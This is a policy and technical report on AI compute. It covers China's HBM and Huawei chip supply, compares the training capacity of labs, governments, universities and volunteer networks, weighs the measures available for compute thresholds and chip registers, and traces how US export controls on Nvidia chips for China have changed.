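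Chinese HBM production is growing quickly from a very low base. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and expects 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Huawei has to compete with other Chinese buyers for this memory. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) reports that ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT.

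Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces almost 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM but gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it still produces about 100 times as much. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does, and US export controls keep it from buying the machines it would need to catch up.

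Each increase in memory supply would help Huawei less than the last. If it smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, compared with an estimated output of nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028.

### Joining weaker chips into larger systems

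Huawei makes up for some of this weakness by joining far more chips with fast links. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. At the conversion rates ChinaTalk uses, those chips equal about 295 H100s, while a rack of 72 B300s equals about 180.

Huawei's approach requires extra equipment and power. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* lists 6,912 optical modules per system, or 18 per chip, whereas Nvidia connects the GPUs inside its racks with copper. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 42 of the Huawei systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or roughly 550 kilowatts each. A 72-GPU Nvidia rack needs about 140 kilowatts, based on the Abilene site's 2 kilowatts per chip.

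Whole data centres show the same difference. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, two and a half times the figure for Colossus 2. A cluster for a training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 390 megawatts at Horinger's efficiency and 160 at Colossus 2's. Horinger also cost about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, more than two and a half times the figure for Abilene.

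Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 chips, and a version with 15,488 should follow in late 2027. Huawei gives the link speed as 1 TB/s per chip, but that is only how fast a chip can send data into the shared network. Data for a distant chip has to cross several layers of switches, which may be congested, unlike in a 72-GPU Nvidia rack. Huawei hasn't published the speeds between distant chips, so outsiders can't yet tell how well a large training run would work on the system. It would probably best suit a sparse model whose experts mostly exchange data with nearby chips.

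### What Chinese developers have trained on

The best evidence that a Chinese company can train a large model on domestic chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company, which reports training LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, the training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the sparse example.

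Meituan didn't name the chip, but said it had less memory than the 80 GB H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer it was probably Huawei's 64 GB Ascend 910B or something similar. Assuming 30% utilisation and a large allowance for failures, they estimate the run took about 33 days. They find the claim plausible, though nobody outside Meituan can confirm how smoothly the run went.

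The small memory on each chip is a more likely cause of Meituan's bottleneck than the total amount of memory, since it means more splitting and recomputation. The total can't have been the limit, because at 16 bytes per parameter the model needs 25.6 TB, which 400 chips of 64 GB could hold, and the cluster had 125 times that many chips. Meituan divided the work in six ways, and says the way it grouped its machines raised throughput by about 30%.

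Other developers seem to use domestic chips mostly for work other than pre-training. Reuters reported that DeepSeek did some of V4's training on Ascend chips, but nobody has shown that this included pre-training. In a leaked conversation with investors, DeepSeek's founder reportedly put its allocation at about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that these could serve its users and do much of its reinforcement learning, and they believe that DeepSeek and Moonshot still keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* counts 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips. The count predates LongCat 2.0 and deserves some caution because WireScreen sells supply-chain data.

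### How far memory limits China

Analysts disagree about whether HBM is China's main constraint. Epoch AI considers it the binding limit on Huawei's production for now, but expects the weakness of the chips themselves to become the main constraint by about 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts more weight on the overall gap in manufacturing, and argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output.

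In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Liao argues instead that what matters is how many chips Huawei can join into one effective system. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI also points to the software for Chinese chips, which it describes as unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

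These views conflict less than they seem to, because HBM and manufacturing largely determine how many chips China gets, while links and software determine how much of their speed a training run can use. The HBM shortage matters more for larger runs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 27,000 Ascend 950DTs could do that much computation in 90 days. Huawei will make 320,000 of them in 2026, so a company with good access could get enough. At the same rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 560,000, more than Huawei can make this year with the HBM available to it.

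The HBM shortage may also matter less for training than for serving. The Ascend 950PR, which uses no HBM, has about half the H100's arithmetic speed and about half its memory speed, so it can do roughly as much arithmetic for each byte it fetches. In theory, large matrix multiplications should keep it about as busy as an H100. Huawei designed the chip for the part of serving that reads a user's prompt, and there is no public evidence that anyone has trained a large model on it. But if it works for training, the 560,000 chips would be a little over half of this year's Ascend 950 output of 1.07 million. The hard part would be getting that many into one cluster when every Chinese developer wants some.

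Imports could change this faster than domestic factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. One Epoch AI estimate puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Governments, universities and smaller laboratories

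Governments used to own the largest machines, but their leading AI systems grew only 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, while companies' systems grew 2.7-fold. The largest known public machine in March 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts its speed at 22% of that of Colossus, SpaceXAI's earlier site, or about 44,000 H100s. That would be enough to train the dense example in under a month if the laboratory set aside its other work and its engineers reached 35% utilisation. Piper's low speeds on a scientific supercomputer suggest that the engineers might not reach that level.

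University researchers often work with much less. In Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), the A100 is still the chip that research papers mention most, with 15,327 citations, followed by the H100 and H200 with 9,823. The Blackwell generation has only 902. The RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory and no NVLink, has 6,557. By the standard count, eight RTX 4090s could hold a model of 12 billion parameters, with no room left for activations.

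A university with 256 H100s would be comparatively well equipped. It could fit either example model in memory, but at 35% utilisation it would need about 3.2 years to train the sparse one and 13.6 years for the dense one.

Companies such as Arcee, which trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 B300s, fall between these groups and the leaders. They can train a respectable sparse model in a few months, and could train larger ones if they could afford more chips.

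### The actors compared

The table applies the 90-day test to one example of each kind of actor. It assumes that the whole cluster is used for a single run at 35% utilisation, except in the rows for Meituan and the volunteer network, which use estimates of what those groups achieved. El Capitan probably compares less well with other clusters now than when its figures were compiled. The university is hypothetical.

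| Actor | Chips in one cluster | Memory per chip | Links | Largest 90-day run, FLOP | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory, own site (SpaceXAI, Colossus 2) | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | 192–288 GB on Blackwell chips | NVLink and data-centre network | 4 × 10²⁷ | Nov 2026, Epoch AI |
| Cloud company renting to a laboratory (Oracle for OpenAI, Abilene) | 1,019,000 H100-equivalents | 288 GB on B300s | NVLink and data-centre network | 3 × 10²⁷ | Nov 2026, Epoch AI |
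| Second-tier laboratory (Arcee) | 2,048 B300s | 288 GB | NVLink in servers of eight, then network | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2026, Arcee |
| Chinese company (Meituan) | 50,000, probably Ascend 910B | 64 GB | Fast links in groups of up to 48 machines, then network | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2026, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham |
| Chinese company (Huawei, Horinger) | 81,000 H100-equivalents | 64–128 GB | Huawei's own links, then network | 2 × 10²⁶ | Nov 2026, Epoch AI |
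| Government (El Capitan) | 44,000 H100-equivalents | 128 GB | Fast links in groups of four, then network | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Mar 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| University (hypothetical) | 256 H100s | 80 GB | NVLink in servers of eight, then network | 7 × 10²³ | Assumed |
| Volunteer network (Covenant-72B) | About 135 B200s at a time | 192 GB | Internet between sites | 5 × 10²³ | 2026, Lidin and colleagues |

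Real training runs use much less compute than these ceilings. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. A tenth of Colossus 2's ceiling is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Horinger's ceiling is also generous, because its buildings may not share a network and Chinese runs have lost more time to failures. Under Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's assumptions for LongCat, Horinger's ceiling would be about 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

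The main limit for most of these actors is the number of chips. Arcee's cluster has 590 TB of memory, about 90 times the minimum for the dense example, and its links are good enough for efficient training. A well-equipped university is in the same position with fewer chips. Governments could afford far larger clusters than they have, so their number of chips is partly a choice.

Chinese companies are short of chips partly because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many good chips Huawei can make. The small memory on each chip slowed Meituan's LongCat training run but didn't prevent it. Weaker links between chips would hurt Chinese companies more in runs ten or twenty times larger, where data has to travel between many separate groups of chips.

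Memory alone stops only actors who train on a few machines, such as a research group with gaming cards or a volunteer whose server must hold a complete copy of the model. Slow links stop owners of scattered chips from training in the ordinary way. Volunteer networks have largely solved that problem for models of around 70 billion parameters, but they would still need hundreds of times as many chips to attempt a run the size of Grok 4's in a reasonable time.

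## Choosing what a rule on compute should measure

Most of the actors compared above mainly lack chips, so a regulator who wants to oversee large training runs could count chips. The regulator could instead measure a cluster's speed, link speed or memory, or the amount of arithmetic used to train each model. Laws and proposals have used all of these measures, and the choice affects which developers a rule covers.

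### What makes compute governable

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can control computing hardware more easily than the other inputs to AI, for four reasons. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power; they calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable, because people must own or rent a chip to use it, and whoever holds the chip can refuse access. It is quantifiable, because regulators can count chips and look up their speed, memory and link bandwidth. It also comes from few suppliers. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

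Data and algorithms are much harder to control than compute. Once a researcher has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempts in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Of the four properties, detectability depends most on the need for fast links. A company that needs fast links between all its chips will usually put them in one place, where the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are easy to see. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that training across many data centres could weaken this property. Excludability and the small number of suppliers depend only on how many chips a run needs. A company that spreads 186,000 H100s over 20 sites still has to buy or rent all of them. Quantifiability is a mixed case, because the arithmetic in a run is the same wherever the chips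 are, but the size of a "cluster" depends on which chips the regulator counts together.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar conclusion by asking which parts of an international agreement would fail first if the compute needed for a violation kept falling. Tracking new chips would keep working, because inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a registered site. Finding hidden sites would fail first, because small ones look like ordinary buildings and employ few people who might reveal them. They also note that Epoch AI has traced about 78% of the world's AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only 15%. The 15% figure comes from a survey of large sites alone, so a determined search could find more. Even so, it seems much easier to find out who owns chips than where they are.

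A rule that measures how many chips each company owns may be enough for now. In *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published in Transformer, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only around a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, even when all of a company's sites are counted together, so governments have a short list to watch. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because low-communication methods let a run use chips in more places without reducing the number it needs.

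### Five measures compared

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models that took a lot of arithmetic to train, wherever the chips were | Capability that comes from better methods or from more work at the time of use | Developers' reports, compared with chip-hours or with model size and training text |
| Cluster speed | Capacity to train, before a run starts | Several sites working together; what the chips are doing | Chip counts, power use, satellite images of large sites |
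| Link speed | Chips with good enough connections for ordinary training | Training that needs little communication | Inspection of network equipment |
| Memory | Clusters that can hold a large model | Whether the cluster trains the model or only serves it | Chip counts, since each type of chip has a known amount of memory |
| Chips held | Anyone with many chips, in one place or several | Who rents the chips; what they are doing | Sales records, registers and inspections |

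### Training compute

Most laws on large AI models measure training compute. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. Providers may contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, as its page on *Article 51* explains.

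California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute and requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses training compute to define the models it covers.

The table applies these thresholds to four models from earlier sections. It also gives the peak 16-bit speed of each cluster, which matters for the US order discussed below. For the sparse example and Grok 4, this is the speed a cluster would need to finish training in 90 days at 35% utilisation.

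| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Thresholds crossed | Cluster speed, FLOP/s | Memory at 16 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | None | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 10.7 TB |
| Sparse example | 9 × 10²⁴ | None | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 16 TB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | EU | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 TB |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | EU and California | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | Unknown |

The sparse example falls just below the EU threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B is well above it. A rule based on memory would rank the sparse example above Llama 3.1 405B.

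Developers can estimate training compute fairly well. Guidelines issued in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025) include a hardware-based method and an architecture-based one. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, running time and utilisation. The architecture-based method uses the model's design and the amount of training text, as in the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

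For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware method gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if we apply the main stage's 41% utilisation to all the chip-hours, while the rule of 6 gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. That 18% gap makes no difference for a model so far above the 10²⁵ threshold, but a gap of that size could matter for Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which the rule of 6 puts almost exactly at the threshold.

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model crosses the threshold or when they expect it to, and must include their estimate and method. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act expects providers to know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, because large runs take so much planning.

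Outsiders have more trouble checking these reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records already show which chips a customer used and for how long, but each company's records cover only its own cloud and leave out chips that developers own. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in tests, but nobody was trying to mislead it. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips would be more direct, but might take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread.

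*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six possible sources of evidence for verifying an international agreement. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical measures until researchers make substantial progress on them.

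A threshold for whole models also needs a rule for modified ones. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a developer who modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule will cover hardly anyone who adapts that model.

### Cluster speed and the repealed US order

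Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set thresholds for both models and hardware. Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The order also required reports on any computing cluster housed in a single data centre, connected by a network of more than 100 Gbit/s, and with a theoretical peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order still showed governments can run such a reporting system, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies had reason to mislead.

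About 101,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic would meet the speed condition. The order did not specify a numerical precision, so about 51,000 would have been enough with 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. The government would therefore have learned about such a cluster before its owner had trained anything reportable on it.

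A site that large is also easy to verify from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites down to about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. That is a tenth of the order's threshold when performance is measured in 16-bit arithmetic.

This definition treats each data centre separately, so it works poorly for training across several sites. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster would have about 160,000 GPUs each on average. A site of that size would have been reportable, but the government would have received 23 separate reports, with nothing to show that the sites formed one machine. If a company had spread the same capacity across many sites too small to be reportable and trained a single model on all of them, the order would have required it to report the training run but none of the clusters.

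The network condition doesn't solve this. Practically any cluster built for AI meets it, since even Meta's 2024 network gave each GPU 400 Gbit/s. It mainly excludes loosely connected machines. A slow link between sites no longer proves that their chips are working separately, as Google's run across four US regions showed. A better definition would count all the chips working on the same model, wherever they are. But a regulator can't tell from a satellite image which chips those are, and would have to rely on records from the company or its network providers.

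### Registering much smaller clusters

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far stricter rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI much more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. Under their draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. Countries would also have to register and monitor every cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s.

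Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to perform work together. The bandwidth threshold is meant to be higher than the speed of internet connections outside data centres, so that ordinary users don't break the rule by accident. The last condition avoids the weakness of the US order because it doesn't depend on location or link speed, but it is the hardest to check because inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing.

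The figure of 16 H100s is based on how long a training run would take. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which gives 16 H100s a combined speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that speed, the chips would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Scher and colleagues accept that people might do the smaller run on unregistered chips, but they consider two years long enough to make the larger one impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own that many.

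Scher and colleagues concede that a threshold this low would be hard to enforce. They consider sites with 10,000 chips fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Governments would have to rely on mandatory reporting, sales records and whistleblowers. The political obstacles are larger, and Scher and colleagues say the will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

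In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that thresholds based on compute alone leave a gap in oversight, and proposes also registering clusters with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. The definition in Scher and colleagues' draft includes the same figure, the combined memory of 16 H100s. At the standard 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB can hold the training state of a model with 80 billion parameters, with no room left for activations.

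A memory threshold, unlike a speed threshold, relates directly to the size of the model a site can train. But it also covers many sites that don't train models. At 8 bits per parameter, each copy of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 GB, so a company that served four copies to its customers would have to register.

### Counting the chips themselves

A register of chips avoids the problem of defining a cluster. Scher and colleagues' register covers only chips in clusters above their threshold, but it shows how a register could record the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where possible. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Because few companies make advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory, inspectors could start tracking new chips at the factory. Export controls also rely on these suppliers, but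 they mostly limit the properties of individual chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a register of chip owners would attribute that capacity to cloud companies. Governments could fill this gap by requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of large customers. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. The companies wouldn't need to look at the customer's data or code. Someone who used several cloud companies would still appear as several smaller customers unless the companies shared information.

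A register of who has the chips doesn't show which models they train, so it can't replace thresholds for models. Sastry and colleagues point out that the two work well together. If regulators know what hardware a developer has, they can judge whether its reported training compute is plausible.

### Better methods and distillation

Critics of compute thresholds argue that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. Epoch AI estimates that the amount needed falls about threefold a year. Developers can also produce a capable model with much less compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one.

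One reply, from Kryś and colleagues, is that the largest developers can quickly adopt any innovation that helps smaller rivals, so the most capable models will probably still come from those with the most compute. Distillation also needs a stronger model to learn from, and a threshold may already have covered that model. Under EU rules, according to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant of a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose, although this doesn't by itself put it in the systemic-risk category.

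These replies work well for a rule meant to give governments early notice of new capabilities, but they don't help a rule meant to keep a particular capability out of reach permanently, because developers with less compute will eventually catch up. Scher and colleagues accept this, so their draft agreement also restricts research on better training methods, which would be far more intrusive than any compute threshold. Without that restriction, they say, the smallest cluster that governments must monitor would have to shrink to a third of its size each year. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years.

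### Capability that comes after pre-training

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the compute thresholds in the EU Act and the former US order do not cover inference, the computation a model does when people use it. Models can now do better by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at a problem. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough extra inference. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds in general, but even a much smaller effect would make training compute a less reliable guide to risk. Ansari concludes that thresholds are "necessary" but "not sufficient".

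Reinforcement learning is easier to include, because it changes the model and so counts as training. But the rule has to specify whether to count the compute used to generate text for the model's own training. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, counting only the machines that updated the model would have missed 80% of the compute. Transformer also warns that a shift towards reinforcement learning could make frontier training harder to see, because the sites need to communicate less.

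Governments could instead regulate the use of models directly, but Sastry and colleagues doubt that this would be enough for the most severe risks. A single copy of a model needs few chips to run, and once someone has leaked or stolen the weights, regulators can't find every copy. Ansari surveys 20 ways to govern inference and judges none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, even though companies already use the technology behind 15 of them commercially.

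Rules on hardware cover a company that serves a model to millions of people, whether or not it trains anything, because serving that many people takes a lot of chips. They don't cover someone who runs a few copies in private.

### Thresholds that go out of date

A fixed threshold can become too low for one purpose and too high for another. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. If frontier compute has grown fivefold a year since then, a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should have risen 25-fold by August 2026, to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability should have fallen ninefold, to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Legislators therefore have to choose between these aims before they can sensibly update the threshold.

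The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial threshold to capture the most advanced models, and says the models covered may change as the technology advances and society adapts. This is a reason to raise the threshold over time, and Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to move it to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. The Act lets the Commission change the number but provides no formula. Regular reviews would largely answer the complaint that thresholds become outdated, as long as officials carry them out on time.

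### Large firms and researchers

Compute rules may also favour companies that are already large. A firm with thousands of employees can spare staff to write reports and host inspectors, while a small laboratory may not be able to. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, and their first recommended safeguard is to exempt small-scale computing. Baker and colleagues limit their verification scheme to thousands of chips running for months, partly for the same reason.

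How serious this problem is depends mostly on the threshold. The EU, California and US thresholds would not affect training runs at a university with 256 H100s. In 90 days, the university could do about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the EU threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. Its cluster's speed would be about a four-hundredth of the threshold in the US order.

Scher and colleagues' draft would affect nearly all serious work on the cluster. The cluster is 16 times the draft's limit, and at 35% utilisation it would reach 10²² FLOP in about 31 hours. Any longer run would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only methods on an approved list. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine, and owners could keep their chips, though some might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. But a university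 could not study new training methods at this scale, because the draft is designed to prevent such research.

Newer chips make the same limit even stricter. A standard server with eight B200s has about 18 times the speed of one H100 and 1,536 GB of memory, so a laboratory that bought a single server would have to register it.

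## What US export controls on chips, links and memory have shown

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips based on their link speed, arithmetic speed and memory. Most recently, it has also restricted how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the rules. Exporting a covered chip requires a licence, and BIS has mostly reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial, so it normally refuses them. After several of these rules, Nvidia designed a chip that fell just below the new threshold. Comparing those chips shows which limits made training harder.

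The table gives each chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed that BIS has used since 2023. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The 8-bit figure gives the same result, because the chip is twice as fast on numbers half as long.

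| Chip | TPP | Memory speed | NVLink, two-way | Position under US rules for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Made for China; needed a licence from October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Made for China; needed a licence from October 2023 |
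| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Made for China; needed a licence from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Case-by-case review from January 2026 |

### The link threshold of 2022

The first rule covered a chip only if its arithmetic speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and its connections carried at least 600 GB/s in total, counting both directions. The A100 and H100 met both thresholds. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic speed as the originals but NVLink slowed to 400 GB/s. The H800's ordinary connection to its server adds about 128 GB/s, which keeps the total below the 600 GB/s threshold.

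Nvidia had to lower only one of the two figures to escape the rule, and it lowered link speed, which mattered less for training. At the H800's advertised NVLink speed of 200 GB/s each way, the dense example would take about 11% longer to train than on H100s, or 15% longer at the 160 GB/s that DeepSeek reported. A developer could make up for the slowdown by buying a few more chips, or avoid most of it, as DeepSeek did, by not splitting individual layers across chips.

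The rule also did not restrict the network between servers, where DeepSeek-V3's traffic was heaviest. So the H800 shows that a threshold set at the A100's link speed was too high to hinder training, but it is little evidence of what a much lower threshold would do.

### Arithmetic speed and the H20

BIS dropped the link test a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 now needed a licence, whatever its links. So did a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have sold the same silicon as several smaller chips, each with a TPP below 4,800, for the buyer to join together.

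A milder set of requirements covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, met neither pair of conditions because it has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9.

This time Nvidia had to give up arithmetic speed. An H20 does 148 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, 15% of what an H100 does. Training the dense example in 90 days at 40% utilisation would take about 82,000 H20s instead of 12,300 H100s. Memory would not be an obstacle, since 68 H20s could hold the weights, gradients and optimiser state, a job that would take 81 H100s.

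But the H20 is very good at serving models. The speed of generating text often depends on memory speed, and the H20's memory is 19% faster than the H100's. An H100 has to do about 300 operations for each byte it reads from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, while an H20 needs only 37.

Reinforcement learning also relies heavily on generating text, so the 2023 rule restricted it much less than pre-training. Reasoning models, which depend on this kind of training and write long answers, spread in late 2024 and early 2025. The H20 therefore became more useful to Chinese developers than it was when Nvidia designed it.

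### Memory as a component and as a threshold

In December 2024, BIS restricted HBM itself, requiring a licence for stacks with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack, the kind on an H100, delivers about 819 GB/s from 110 to 120 square millimetres, or roughly 7 GB/s per square millimetre. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the December rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and hold back its own semiconductor industry.

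The HBM control covers memory sold separately, not memory already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 with 96 GB of HBM, while Huawei could no longer legally buy the same memory for its own chips. Huawei has since had to rely on its stockpile, smuggling and a small Chinese supply. No supplier got around the rule by redesigning its HBM, because HBM slow enough to be allowed would be of little use. The closest thing to a workaround is Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which uses ordinary memory.

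In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. Its next product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, used ordinary graphics memory with a reported bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under a reported limit of 1,400 GB/s.

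The effect on training is hard to judge because the restriction didn't last. In July 2025, the US government said it would license H20 exports. By then, Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip.

### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

The next rule loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, barely qualifies, and Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits. The rule sets no limit on link speed, though exporters have to declare it and an independent US laboratory has to confirm it.

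For training, this was a large concession. An H200 does 6.7 times as much arithmetic per second as an H20 and has nearly 50% more memory. It is as fast as an H100 and has full-speed links, so it has none of the limits Nvidia had built into its chips for China since 2022.

The conditions make it hard to design another chip to fit the thresholds, though. The rule covers only products already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. An exporter's shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. A version made only for China, like the H800, would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. The allowance for the H200 will also stop growing once American buyers move on to newer chips.

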